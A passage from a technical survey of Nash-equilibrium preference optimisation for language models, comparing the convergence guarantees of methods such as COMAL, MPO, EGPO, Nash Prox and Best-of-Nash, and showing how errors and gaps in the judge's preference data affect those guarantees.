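A developer could choose a very small τ, but the number of updates in the geometric bound grows like 1/τ². Cutting the bound tenfold takes about 23,000 updates at τ = 0.01, compared with 234 at τ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues use a small τ to show that regularised mirror descent can reduce exploitability in the original game to roughly ε in about 1/ε² updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

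A small τ also helps little if the best answer is rare under μ. Suppose one answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, the others tie with one another, and μ gives the best answer a probability of e^(−100). The regularised equilibrium multiplies its odds by e^(0.1/τ). At τ = 0.01 that factor is e^10, which raises the odds to only e^(−90), so the model would practically never give that answer. Its probability reaches one half only when τ is lowered to 0.001.

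Whether this is a defect depends on how much the developer trusts the judge. Judges are most reliable near their training data, as noted in the first section, and Munos and colleagues add that the developer may want to stay near a policy known to be safe. If the judge prefers one answer to all others but the reference model almost never gives it, the answer could be excellent or the judge could be wrong. A developer who doubts the judge should accept a lower measured win rate to stay near a trusted model.

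This defence doesn't apply to the three-answer game. The reference model gives all three answers often, so the judge's training data would include plenty of each, and the rival's 62% is then a real loss. The same τ limits movement whether or not the judge is reliable there, because the penalty depends only on distance from μ.

### Moving the reference

The penalty stabilises training because it holds the policy near some fixed point, but that point doesn't have to be the starting model forever. COMAL, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, has an outer and an inner loop:

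1. Solve the regularised game with the current policy as the reference.
2. Make the solution the new reference, and repeat.

The idea comes from Nemirovski's 2004 conceptual prox method. The first step can use any method that solves the regularised game, and Liu and colleagues use INPO.

Write π for the current reference and π⁺ for the solution of its regularised game. The equilibrium formula gives

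log( π⁺(y) / π(y) ) = P(y ≻ π⁺) / τ − log Z

This looks like the plain update with η = 1/τ, except that the win rates are against π⁺ instead of π. The plain update scores answers against the model it is leaving, and COMAL scores them against the model it is moving to. Averaging the equation over an original equilibrium π⋆ and over π⁺, then subtracting, gives

KL(π⋆, π) − KL(π⋆, π⁺) = KL(π⁺, π) + ( P(π⋆ ≻ π⁺) − 1/2 ) / τ

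Neither term on the right can be negative, because π⋆ wins at least half the time against any opponent. Each outer round therefore brings the policy closer to the original equilibrium for any value of τ, whereas under the plain update the distance grew in every round of the three-answer game.

With τ = 0.1 and the usual starting point, the first outer round moves the policy to (27.5%, 28%, 44.5%), where INPO would stop. The divergence from the original equilibrium falls from 0.122 to 0.021, and each later round divides it by about five. With τ = 0.5, the inner games are much easier to solve, since a tenfold cut within an inner game takes about 13 updates instead of 234, but each outer round removes only about 15% of the divergence.

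Moving the reference also lets the policy reach a winning answer that starts out rare. At τ = 0.01, each outer round multiplies that answer's odds by e^10, so ten rounds raise them from e^(−100) to even and an eleventh makes the answer nearly certain. A developer would want this with a perfect judge, but it is dangerous with a faulty one because nothing holds the final policy near the starting model. Liu and colleagues recognise the risk of drifting too far and rely on experiments to show that quality does not decline.

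Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, arrived at nearly the same method independently. MPO takes its inner update from magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm by Sokota and colleagues in which the reference acts as a "magnet" for the policy:

π⁺(y) ∝ [ π(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) ) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

MPO's update is the INPO update with step size η/(1 + ητ). If η is small enough compared with τ, each update divides the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + ητ. After a fixed number of updates, MPO replaces the reference with the current policy.

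Wang and colleagues prove that the policy reaches the equilibrium of the original game if each inner game is solved exactly. They state the same result for a fixed number of inner updates, but their proof lets that number go to infinity, so it doesn't establish the fixed-number case. They also refer to an extension for approximate solutions.

The ICLR 2026 version of COMAL, by Liu and colleagues, includes a full convergence proof for approximate solutions. The error allowed in round t is proportional to 1/t⁴, so the number of inner updates needs to grow only like log t. But the constant of proportionality is tiny. For the three-answer game with the usual starting point, the allowed KL divergence in the first round is about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴, which takes about 5,300 inner updates to reach at τ = 0.1. The constant shrinks exponentially with the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability, so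 it is far smaller when there are more answers. The theorem is evidence that small errors don't destroy convergence in principle, but a developer can't use it to decide how long to run the inner loop.

### Looking one step ahead

COMAL has to solve a game in every round because it uses win rates against a policy it hasn't yet computed. Estimating that policy instead takes less computation.

The extragradient method, which dates from the 1970s, takes a trial step, finds the win rates against the trial policy, then goes back and uses them for the real step. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply it to the regularised game:

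trial: π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) )

real: π⁺(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π̃) )

The three-answer game shows the effect of the trial step even without a penalty. Starting from (20%, 50%, 30%) with η = 1, the trial policy is (17.8%, 47.8%, 34.3%), the same as the plain update's result. Answer a does better against this policy than against the starting policy, and b does worse. Updating the starting policy with these new win rates gives (18.4%, 47.0%, 34.6%). This lowers the divergence from the equilibrium from 0.122 to 0.117, whereas the plain update raises it to 0.127.

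Looking ahead largely cancels the outward push, so η no longer has to shrink with τ. The number of updates needed to solve the regularised game then grows like 1/τ instead of 1/τ². With a small τ, EGPO gets within δ of the original equilibrium in about 1/δ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues compare the methods' rates, listing this as a last-iterate guarantee and giving MPO a slower 1/δ². They define δ by the duality gap, which is twice the exploitability. Each EGPO round needs two sets of comparisons, one for the trial step and one for the real step.

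Optimistic methods save one of these sets. They assume that win rates will keep changing as they did in the last round, and so use the previous round's results in place of a fresh trial. As a single formula, the optimistic multiplicative-weights update is

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( η · [ 2 P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ π_prev) ] )

where π_prev is the policy from one round earlier. If an answer's win rate has dropped from 60% to 55%, the update treats it as 50%. The method therefore stops favouring an answer earlier than the plain update does, which counteracts the overshoot.

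ONPO (2025), whose team includes INPO's first author, Yuheng Zhang, uses this idea with an inner optimisation in each round. Chen and colleagues list a rate of about 1/δ for the average of all its policies, so ONPO doesn't solve the storage problem from the previous section.

Chen and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for the optimistic update without any penalty. Let L be the largest margin in the game. If ηL is below 1/2, which in the three-answer game means η < 1.25, the policy may still fluctuate during a burn-in phase, but its divergence from an equilibrium of the original game then shrinks geometrically. In their simulations with tables of ten answers, the divergence shrank geometrically in every game under this update, while under the regularised methods it stalled at a level set by τ.

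Chen and colleagues also show that when there are several equilibria, the method reaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting model gives one of two equivalent paraphrases twice as often as the other, the final model does too. This preserves a little of the penalty's effect, since the relative probabilities of responses stay the same where the judge has no preference between them.

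The burn-in phase could be very long. If the equilibrium gives n answers equal probability, the bound on the phase's length grows at least like n⁸. Chen and colleagues regard this as an improvement on the exponential bound Wei and colleagues gave in 2020, and believe the true figure is smaller still. But some dependence on the game is unavoidable, because Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for a broad class of methods including this one, last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in games with two moves per player.

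### Must every answer appear in the equilibrium?

COMAL's convergence theorem and Chen and colleagues' theorem both assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every available answer. For COMAL, the available answers are those the starting model can produce. Liu and colleagues, who call this assumption mild, made it in 2024 and kept it in the ICLR 2026 version for both exact and approximate inner solutions.

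For language models, it is a strong assumption that the equilibrium gives every available answer positive probability. This fails on every prompt with a Condorcet winner, because the equilibrium then gives only that answer. It also fails if even one available answer loses to the equilibrium mix. Since a language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, the assumption would require gibberish to appear in the equilibrium.

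An equilibrium can leave out some answers even when all of them are reasonable. If a fourth answer, d, is added to the three-answer game and wins less than half the time against the mix (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), that mix is still the equilibrium and d gets no probability. If d wins more than half the time, the equilibrium changes and at least one other answer drops out. All four can appear only if d wins exactly half the time. For any even number of answers, an equilibrium can include all of them only if the margins satisfy an exact equation. Chen and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their simulations because they build the games around equilibria chosen in advance.

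The proofs assume that the equilibrium includes every answer, which keeps the policy away from the boundary, where some answers have probability zero. Suppose the policy has nearly settled on a few answers, and a rare answer beats them. The rare answer's recovery time is roughly the negative logarithm of its probability divided by the margin by which it wins. Under the assumption, the KL divergence from the equilibrium limits how rare any answer can become, and so how long recovery can take. The divergence puts no such limit on answers that the equilibrium excludes, so their recovery time has no upper bound.

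The methods can still converge when the assumption fails. The COMAL equation above holds for any equilibrium, and when there is a Condorcet winner, it is enough to prove convergence. Let m be the winner's smallest margin over any other answer. Then P(π⋆ ≻ π⁺) − 1/2 is at least m times the probability that π⁺ gives to other answers. Each outer round therefore reduces the divergence by at least m/τ times that probability. The divergence can't fall below zero, so the probability of the other answers must go to zero.

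The same argument shows that the policy drops bad answers when the good ones form a cycle. If an answer loses to the equilibrium by a fixed margin, its probability eventually falls to zero, which leaves the policy with the answers in the equilibrium.

An older theorem by Wei and colleagues partly fills this gap for the optimistic update. It requires a unique equilibrium but allows that equilibrium to give some answers zero probability, so it covers games with a Condorcet winner. Chen and colleagues object that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria. This is plausible for text, since many answers differ in ways that no judge notices, but because the judge treats such answers as tied, most of the choice between equilibria is unimportant.

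*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly* (2026) proves, with neither assumption, that a regret-matching method converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves, without restarts or a step size. For each move, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that move would have done than the moves actually played. Keeping these totals is possible for three answers but not for every text a language model could write. Still, the result shows that last-iterate convergence doesn't inherently require an equilibrium that includes every answer.

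### The guarantees side by side

In the table, T and k count updates, δ is the target duality gap, and rates with "about" ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Equilibrium | Policy that converges | Main assumption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | Shrinking steps | KL ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) |
| INPO, shrinking steps | Regularised | Last | Bounded log-ratios | KL ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)) |
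| INPO's update, fixed step | Regularised | Last | η ≤ τ/(τ² + 0.5) | KL shrinks like (1 − ητ/2)^k |
| COMAL | Original | Last | An equilibrium includes every answer; inner games solved almost exactly | None proved for the outer loop |
| MPO | Original | Last | Inner games solved in the limit | About 1/δ² updates |
| EGPO | Original, to within δ | Last | τ small enough for the chosen δ | About 1/δ updates |
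| ONPO | Original | Average | Inner optimisation solved in each round | About 1/δ updates |
| Optimistic update (Chen and colleagues) | Original | Last | An equilibrium includes every answer | Geometric after burn-in |
| Optimistic update (Wei and colleagues) | Original | Last | Unique equilibrium | Geometric after a burn-in with a much longer bound |

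## Do the convergence proofs cover neural networks trained on samples?

The proofs mostly don't cover neural networks trained on samples. The theorems in the previous section assume exact win rates, exact updates and a table in which the probability of each answer can be adjusted separately. Munos and colleagues prove convergence for tables and describe their neural-network versions only as "inspired by the tabular algorithms". *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* notes that most algorithms in the field began as tabular algorithms, so moving them to networks opens a gap between theory and implementation.

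### How a network differs from a table

The update formulas in the proofs set each answer's probability independently, but in a neural network, answers share parameters. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, while a network has only a few billion parameters. A training step that makes one answer more likely therefore also changes the probabilities of many others, on the same prompt and on different ones, which is how the network generalises.

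Win rates come from sampled comparisons. Estimating one answer's win rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 verdicts, but many methods use a single verdict per pair.

The updates are inexact too. Training minimises a loss whose minimum is the exact update, but it stops after a limited number of gradient steps, and there may be no parameter setting that produces the exact update. Rosset and colleagues prove a theorem about part of this error. It bounds the average squared distance between the learnt policy and the exact update in terms of the sample size, the size of the policy class and how well the training answers cover the relevant ones. But the theorem assumes that some network in the class expresses the exact update, which Tsai and colleagues point out is not guaranteed for neural networks. (Poor coverage is a matter for the next section.)

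### One network may have no equilibrium

Von Neumann's minimax theorem requires a convex set of policies, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. But the policies a single network can express generally don't form such a set.

The three-answer game shows how a network's limits can leave it without an equilibrium. A network might have one parameter, an angle, that moves the policy around a circle centred on the equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Each answer's share swings up to 24 percentage points either side of its equilibrium value. Every policy on the circle then loses to the one a quarter-turn ahead, which wins 56% of the time. The best win rate that the network can guarantee against other policies on the circle is therefore 44%, not 50%, and no setting of the angle is an equilibrium. The policies on the circle average to the equilibrium at its centre, but the network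 can't represent that policy.

A real network could easily fit three probabilities, but it can't fit 10^500 of them independently, and nobody knows whether the policies it can express include an equilibrium. A developer could restore the guarantee by choosing at random among several networks for each answer, but that again requires storing them all.

### Winning half the time on average

A shared network can also reach 50% on average over prompts while losing badly on some of them. Suppose half the prompts ask for an explanation and half for a simple fact. Long answers beat short ones 80% of the time on explanations, and short answers beat long ones 70% of the time on facts. A very limited network has one length setting for both kinds of prompt.

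Within this class, the equilibrium is to always answer at length. Against a model that always gives short answers, this policy wins 80% of the time on explanations but only 30% on facts, which averages 55%. A more flexible model that adapted its length to the prompt would beat it 60% of the time overall.

The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If more than 60% of them were requests for simple facts, the equilibrium would switch to always giving short answers, although nobody's preferences had changed. An average win rate doesn't show this, so a developer would have to measure win rates separately for different kinds of prompt.

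### Self-play policy gradient

Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for policies that depend on shared parameters and learn from sampled comparisons. Their target is the regularised equilibrium over all possible policies, which always exists, even if the network can't express it. They begin with a simple method, self-play policy gradient:

1. Sample a prompt and two answers, y and y′, from the current model. Ask the judge for one verdict p, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses.
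2. Compute h = log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y′)/μ(y′)), which measures how far training has already favoured y over y′.
3. Compute the weight A = 1/2 − p + τh, and clip it to a fixed range so that extreme values can't dominate.
4. Move the parameters by −γ · A · ∇h, averaged over a batch, where γ is the learning rate and ∇h is the gradient of h.

At the start, h is zero, so if y wins, A is −1/2 and the step makes y more likely relative to y′. After a win, the step shrinks as h grows and is zero when h reaches 1/(2τ).

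This turns out to be an existing method, online IPO. Online IPO also samples two answers from the current model, and it minimises

( h − (p − 1/2)/τ )²

The gradient of this loss is (2/τ) · A · ∇h, the same as above apart from a constant and the clipping. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two gradients agree on average, and Tiapkin and colleagues observe that they agree for every sample. Their convergence theorem therefore covers online IPO as well. (Online IPO keeps the starting model as its reference, unlike the iterative IPO of earlier sections, which resets the reference every round and circles.)

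### Steep enough everywhere

A network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so gradient descent could stall far from equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues rule this out by assuming gradient dominance, also known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. If S is the model's exploitability in the regularised game and g is the gradient, then

‖g‖² + ε₀ ≥ 2m · S

for some positive m. In other words, the slope is steep wherever the model is exploitable. The slack ε₀ allows for what the network can't express. In the example with long and short answers, no setting of the length brings the exploitability against all rivals below 0.1, so the inequality can hold only with some slack.

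The theorem also requires the penalty to be strong relative to the network's sensitivity. Let G be the most that the policy can change per unit of change in the parameters, adding up the absolute changes in all the probabilities. The condition is

τ · m ≥ G²

With exact gradients and a suitable learning rate, S then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, down to a floor proportional to ε₀/m.

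This condition exists because the target moves. In ordinary training the loss stays fixed while the model descends. Here S compares the model with its best response, meaning the policy that does best against it once the penalty is included, and each step changes that best response. A step reduces S by about γ‖g‖², but the shift in the best response can raise it by up to

γ · G · ‖g‖ · √( S/(2τ) )

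A stronger penalty makes this term smaller by keeping the best response close to the model. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because both effects are proportional to γ. Progress outweighs the shift if ‖g‖ is larger than G√(S/(2τ)). If gradient dominance holds without slack, ‖g‖ is at least √(2mS), which is large enough when τm exceeds G²/4. The actual condition is four times stricter, which leaves room for the terms this sketch omits.

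### Why the batches have to grow

Sampling noise also moves the best response. In ordinary gradient descent, noise adds an error proportional to γ², so shrinking the learning rate γ removes it. Here, part of the error is proportional to γ, as is the progress at each step, so shrinking γ would not remove that part and S would stay above zero.

Tiapkin and colleagues therefore increase the number of comparisons per step in proportion to the step number t, while the learning rate falls like 1/t, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. They note that the existing analysis of EGPO implicitly relies on the same kind of assumption.

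Their results cover two settings and are stated for reaching a regularised exploitability of about ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The last column follows from the constants in their proofs.

| Setting | Steps | Comparisons | Smallest τ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, with a separate parameter for each of n answers that are equally likely under μ | 1/ε | 1/ε² | About n² + n + 1 |
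| Many prompts, with a network that satisfies the Fisher condition | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | At least 1.4 times the number of parameters |

Cutting ε tenfold takes 100 times as many comparisons in the first setting and 10,000 times as many in the second. The second is slower because the reference policy may give some answers almost no probability on some prompts. The log-ratios can then be huge, so a tighter target requires a wider clipping range, which increases the noise. The faster rate still holds if 1/μ(y), taken at the rarest answer to each prompt, has a finite average over prompts. This condition helps little for text, where a single answer with probability e^(−100) makes that value at least e^100 for its prompt.

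The minimum penalty strength τ that the theorem allows is a more serious problem. With three equally likely answers, it is about 13. The regularised equilibrium of the three-answer game then gives each answer a probability within 0.1 percentage points of one third, so training would change almost nothing. For a network with four billion parameters, τ would have to exceed five billion. In this form, the theorem covers only runs whose penalty is too strong for training to be useful.

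### Do language models satisfy these assumptions?

Even in the one-prompt setting, gradient dominance holds only if answers are kept from becoming too rare. A policy gradient moves each answer's parameter in proportion to that answer's probability, so the parameters of rare answers barely change. The time a rare answer takes to recover grows with 1/probability, rather than with the logarithm of 1/probability as under the multiplicative-weights update. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore reset any answer that falls below a minimum probability, taking the difference from the answer that has gained most relative to a fixed distribution. They prove that the reset never increases exploitability if the minimum is low enough. The reset is easy to apply with three answers but not with a language model, because nobody can list all the texts that the model has made too rare.

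The Fisher condition in the second setting requires every direction of change in the parameters to alter the policy by some minimum amount. Tiapkin and colleagues cite families of neural policies that satisfy it, but standard language models do not, because they contain redundant parameters. For example, low-rank adapters, which Tiapkin and colleagues use in their language-model runs, multiply two small matrices together. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model unchanged, so some directions of change do not alter the policy. Gradient dominance might still hold, since the Fisher condition is only one way to prove it.

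### A second anchor

To avoid needing such a large τ, Tiapkin and colleagues add a second, temporary penalty. In each outer round, the model pays τ times its KL divergence from the starting model and τ₂ times its KL divergence from its own policy at the end of the previous round. Together these act as one penalty of strength τ + τ₂ towards a blend of the two anchors:

anchor(y) ∝ μ(y)^(τ/(τ+τ₂)) · π_prev(y)^(τ₂/(τ+τ₂))

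Self-play policy gradient then solves the game for that round. Only the sum τ + τ₂ has to satisfy the strength condition, so τ can be small. The extra penalty doesn't change where the method ends up, because it vanishes once the policy stops changing between rounds. This is the proximal-point method, the same idea as in COMAL, except that the policy is regularised towards the starting model throughout, so the method moves towards the regularised equilibrium.

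If every inner game is solved exactly, the bound after k outer rounds is

KL(π⋆_τ, π_k) ≤ (1 + τ/(2τ₂))^(−k) · KL(π⋆_τ, μ)

Inexact inner solutions keep the bound from falling below a level that depends on their error. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that, for any τ up to 1, the numbers of steps and comparisons the whole procedure needs are of the same order as in the table above. However, the constants can be large. For three equally likely answers and τ = 0.1, τ₂ has to be about 13, so the bound falls by only 0.4% per outer round, and a tenfold cut takes about 600 rounds. Each round contains an inner game with its own growing batches. The second anchor removes the lower limit on τ, but the proof still relies on gradient dominance and the other assumptions about the network.

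The practical version, Nash Prox, merges the two loops. It keeps the starting model and a "target" model as anchors. After each training step, the target's parameters move a fraction of the way towards the current model's. If the fraction is 1%, one outer round corresponds to roughly 100 steps. The loss is the online IPO loss, except that h becomes a weighted average of the log-ratio gaps measured from the two anchors, and the divisor τ becomes τ + τ₂. The proof covers the two-loop method with growing batches, so it motivates Nash Prox but doesn't guarantee that it converges.

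### The simulations

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on an artificial game in which each prompt is a matrix of random numbers and the policy is a neural network that chooses from a fixed set of answers. The judge's preferences depend on the matrix and don't fit a Bradley–Terry model. Because the game is small, they could compute exploitability directly, which is impossible for a language model. They averaged exploitability over 25 random seeds.

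Nash Prox reached lower exploitability than Nash-MD, EGPO, online IPO and online DPO. It used a τ₂ ten times as large as τ, and its target moved a smaller fraction of the way toward the model at each step, from a quarter at step 10 to about 3% at step 100. Online DPO diverged, as expected, since it isn't designed to solve this game.

The exploitability of all the other methods sometimes rose instead of falling steadily. EGPO is the most informative case because its trial step stops the circling when the policy is stored as a table, but was not enough to stabilise training with a network. Tiapkin and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but they note that EGPO's policy-gradient form requires sampling uniformly from all possible answers. For a language model, nearly all such answers would be gibberish.

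These results suggest that the second anchor helps in practice, but they come from one family of small games. Some of Nash Prox's lead may also come from tuning, because it has two settings that online IPO lacks, the strength of the second anchor and the speed of the target. A later section covers Nash Prox's language-model runs.

### Is the strength condition necessary?

Tiapkin and colleagues say in their discussion of the theorem that it is unclear whether the condition is an artefact of the analysis or a real requirement for stability. But they describe the unsteady curves in their simulations as a direct demonstration that the condition is necessary.

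The first answer fits the evidence better. The curves show that exploitability does not always fall from one step to the next, but a method can fluctuate and still converge. The optimistic update, for example, fluctuates during its burn-in phase before converging. In the tabular setting, magnetic mirror descent converges without any such condition if its steps are small enough.

A calculation near the equilibrium also suggests that the large τ required by the theorem is an artefact of the proof. Suppose the network can express the regularised equilibrium exactly and every parameter direction affects the policy. In a linear approximation of the exact-gradient update near the equilibrium, the preferences only rotate the parameters around it, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The penalty pulls the parameters inwards with a strength proportional to τ. Small enough steps therefore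 bring the model closer to the equilibrium for any positive τ, even 0.1 in the three-answer game, where the theorem requires 13.

This calculation doesn't settle the question, because it requires the learning rate to shrink along with τ, ignores sampling noise, and doesn't apply to a model that starts far from equilibrium or can't express it. A real run may violate all three restrictions, so the condition could still indicate a real danger there, even if its exact form is too strict.

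### What a developer could check

Some of the assumptions are easy to examine. A developer can measure how much the gradient varies between batches, how often clipping takes effect and how improbable the sampled answers are under the starting model. For a prompt with a short list of allowed answers, the developer can also compute the exact update and see how closely the network can fit it.

Gradient dominance is harder to check because it involves the strongest possible rival. A developer can train a rival against a frozen copy of the model. The rival's advantage in the regularised game, including both penalties, is a lower bound on S. If the rival has a clear advantage while the model's own gradient is close to zero, the model has stalled, and either m is tiny or the slack ε₀ is large.

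The same measurements can test the strength condition. If the slack is negligible, ‖g‖²/(2S) at any point is an upper limit on m, and the largest sensitivity measured is a lower limit on G. The condition fails if τ‖g‖²/(2S) is less than the square of that sensitivity. Passing the test does not prove that the condition holds, because the theorem requires the bounds to hold at every parameter setting that training might visit, and the developer has checked only a few.

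## How do errors and gaps in the preference data affect the guarantee?

The guarantees so far assume a judge that matches people's preferences exactly. In practice, the judge is a model fitted to a limited number of comparisons, or a prompted language model, and its probabilities P̂ differ from the true ones, P. A training method that converges perfectly therefore reaches the equilibrium of P̂, but the win rates that matter to users are those under P.

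### When the judge is nearly right everywhere

Suppose the judge is wrong by at most ε on every pair of answers. Let π̂ be the exact equilibrium under the judge's preferences, and let π be any rival policy.

1. Under the judge, π̂ wins at least half the time, so P̂(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2.
2. P̂(π̂ ≻ π) and P(π̂ ≻ π) average over the same pairs of answers, and on each pair they differ by at most ε, so P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π) − ε.
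3. Hence P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − ε.

If the judge's win probabilities are within three percentage points of the true ones for every pair of responses, a policy that is an equilibrium under the judge wins at least 47% of the time against any other policy. If training stops early, when the policy's exploitability under the judge is δ, its true exploitability is at most δ + ε, where ε is the judge's largest error on any pair.

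The bound applies to win rates, so the answers can still change completely. If people prefer A to B 51% of the time but the judge estimates 49%, the equilibrium switches from always answering A to always answering B. This lowers the true worst-case win rate by only one percentage point, from 50% to 49%.

Some large errors in a learnt judge do not change the resulting policy. Shi and colleagues treat the judge as a distorted copy of the true preferences and point out that a Condorcet winner remains the winner under any distortion that leaves every majority verdict unchanged. A judge that assigns a probability of 51% where the true one is 95% still leads to the same policy. If the judge's two probabilities for each pair sum to one, only the verdicts involving the winner need to be correct, since the winner then beats every alternative under the judge.

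When preferences form a cycle, knowing which answer wins each pairing doesn't determine how often the equilibrium policy gives each answer, but errors in the win rates can still do little harm. A judge that scores every win in the three-answer game at 60% is off by up to 30 percentage points. The equilibrium policy under those scores gives each answer a third of the time, and its true exploitability is only 0.033.

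### One badly judged answer

Suppose the three-answer game has a fourth answer, d. People prefer d to each of the others only 10% of the time, but the judge estimates 60%. Its estimates for every other pair are correct.

Under the judge's preferences, d is a Condorcet winner, so the computed equilibrium always answers d. Its true win rate against a rival that always answers a, b or c is 10%, so its exploitability is 0.4. Picking a, b or c at random would be far better. The ε bound still holds, but only because ε is 0.5 here, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out.

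An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this. If the starting model gives d once in a thousand answers, about 0.2% of randomly sampled pairs compare d with another answer. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains about two such pairs, and a developer would mistake two wrong verdicts for noise.

Training, however, raises the probability of answers the judge scores highly rather than sampling pairs at random. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. With small steps, the plain self-play update multiplies the odds of d against the other three by about e^(0.1η) per round. If d starts with a probability of one in a thousand, it reaches one half after about 69/η rounds.

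The KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. Suppose the starting model gives d a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest between a, b and c in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4. The regularised equilibrium then multiplies the odds of d by e^(0.1/τ). This raises d to just under 0.3% at τ = 0.1, but to 96% at τ = 0.01. The penalty would hold back a rare answer just as much if its 60% win rate were correct.

### Average error times coverage

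Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, work out how much the guarantee can magnify a judge's average error. Their method, Best-of-Nash, does not train the model. It samples N answers to a prompt, has the judge compare every pair, computes the equilibrium among the N answers by linear programming, and returns an answer drawn from that equilibrium.

Two quantities determine the result. The first, ε̄, is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs in which both answers come from the starting model μ. A good test set estimates this. The second is a coverage number:

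C = the largest value, over all policies π, of the average of π(y)/μ(y) when y comes from π

The policy that maximises this average always gives the starting model's rarest answer, so C is one divided by that answer's probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on pairs from any two policies is at most C · ε̄. Hosseini and colleagues use this to prove that

duality gap ≤ 3 · ε̄ · C, provided that N ≥ 4C · log(2/ε̄)

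(The duality gap is twice the exploitability.)

In the fourth-answer example, ε̄ is only about 0.022, but C is at least 1,000. The bound comes to about 67, which is uninformative because no duality gap can exceed 1.

No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Suppose there are ten equally likely answers. According to the judge, the first beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the others tie. The true preferences are the same, except that the first beats the second either 80% or 40% of the time. In both cases ε̄ is only 2.8 points. At 80%, the model should always give the first answer, but at 40%, that strategy loses to the second answer. A method that uses only the judge's preferences can't distinguish these cases, so its exploitability is at least 0.05 in one of them.

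The theorem gives no practical guarantee for free text, because the rarest answers make C so large that no developer could draw enough samples. In the experiments, N was at most 64. With LLaMA3-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Each test used 100 prompts, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the evaluator. These are useful gains over one fixed opponent, but they don't measure how the method performs against its strongest opponent.

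A small N may even protect the method from bad verdicts. In the fourth-answer example, 64 samples include d only about 6% of the time, while 10,000 samples almost always do. The win rate on summaries kept rising up to N = 64, so if the judge in that experiment overrated some rare answers, the samples included too few of them to stop the rise.

### What a fixed dataset has to contain

The judge in the last example was wrong about pairs it could have seen. A fixed dataset can also leave pairs out, and then there may be no data from which to learn those preferences.

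With a reward model, a developer can handle gaps in the data through pessimism, which means assuming the worst about answers the data barely cover and choosing among the rest. The resulting policy performs at least roughly as well as any policy the data cover, including the best one if it is covered.

This fails in a game because the guarantee is also about what rivals might do. A small example has three answers, f, g and h. The dataset contains any number of comparisons between f and g, which come out even, and none that involve h. Two sets of preferences fit these data equally well:

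| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f against g | 50% | 50% |
| f against h | 75% | 0% |
| g against h | 0% | 75% |

In case 1, always answering f is an equilibrium. In case 2, always answering g is. Either way the equilibrium answer appears in every comparison in the dataset. But f loses every time to h in one case, and g does in the other. The best that any method can do is give each answer a third of the time, which wins only 41.7% against the strongest rival in either case. More comparisons of f with g wouldn't help. (Bradley–Terry preferences can't produce this example, because f and g would have equal scores and so would do equally well against h.)

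Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, found this obstacle in zero-sum games more generally. Their proof uses two games that differ in only one of the four combinations of moves. The dataset never includes that combination, so no algorithm can find a good equilibrium in both games, however much data it has. They show that the data must satisfy unilateral coverage, which means the data include the equilibrium strategy against every strategy the opponent could play. This condition is also sufficient when the game is small enough to write down as a table.

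Unilateral coverage doesn't require comparing every pair of answers. If one of 1,000 candidate answers is a Condorcet winner, the dataset needs only the 999 pairs that include it, out of 499,500 possible pairs. But developers don't know which answer is the winner when they collect the data.

Preference games are a special case because both players have the same moves and one's win is the other's loss. Cui and Du's two games don't have that symmetry, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a new pair that does. Even when a method knows that the true preferences are one of two candidates, and the data cover an equilibrium well, its exploitability in the worse of the two cases is at least about 3 points.

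The same paper gives a method, Iterative χPO, with a weaker requirement than unilateral coverage. For any policy the method might produce, the data must provide good coverage of at least one of the strongest rivals, or one nearly as strong, but it can omit weaker rivals. Iterative χPO fits a preference model to the fixed data, then runs self-play against that model with a chi-squared penalty added to the KL penalty. The added penalty is designed to keep an answer's probability from growing by more than a factor of about 1 + 1/τ. At τ = 0.1 that factor is 11, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty alone. In the fourth-answer example, this limit would keep d at or below about 1%.

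The experiments tested only the Bradley–Terry version of χPO, comparing it with DPO by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on summaries. At a usual setting, τ = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the win rates were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. With τ = 0.005 and four passes, χPO still won 51.6%, while DPO won only 0.5%. The stronger penalty in χPO therefore prevented a collapse when the model was trained for longer with a smaller τ on a fixed dataset, but these runs did not involve self-play.

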